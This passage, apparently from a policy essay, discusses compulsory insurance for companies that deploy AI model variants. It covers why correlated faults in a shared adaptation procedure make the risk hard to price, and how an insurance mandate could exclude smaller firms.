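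Compulsory insurance would ensure that a small company could pay its victims, and insurers could demand snapshots and test results before covering it. But the risk is hard to price. Suppose the variants injure an average of 100 people a year. If the injuries come from unrelated faults in different variants, the yearly number will usually be between 80 and 120. If they come from a fault in the adaptation procedure that has a 1% chance of occurring each year and would injure 10,000 people, a year in which it occurred would cost $10 billion. All the variants share one procedure, so an insurer would have to plan for both kinds of fault.

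Insurers have been cautious even about ordinary AI products. In late 2025 several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley, sought permission to exclude AI claims from standard business policies. A law requiring companies to carry insurance could therefore keep smaller ones out of the market, unless the government limited the amount of cover they needed or paid for the largest losses. Either choice would leave victims or taxpayers with part of the risk.
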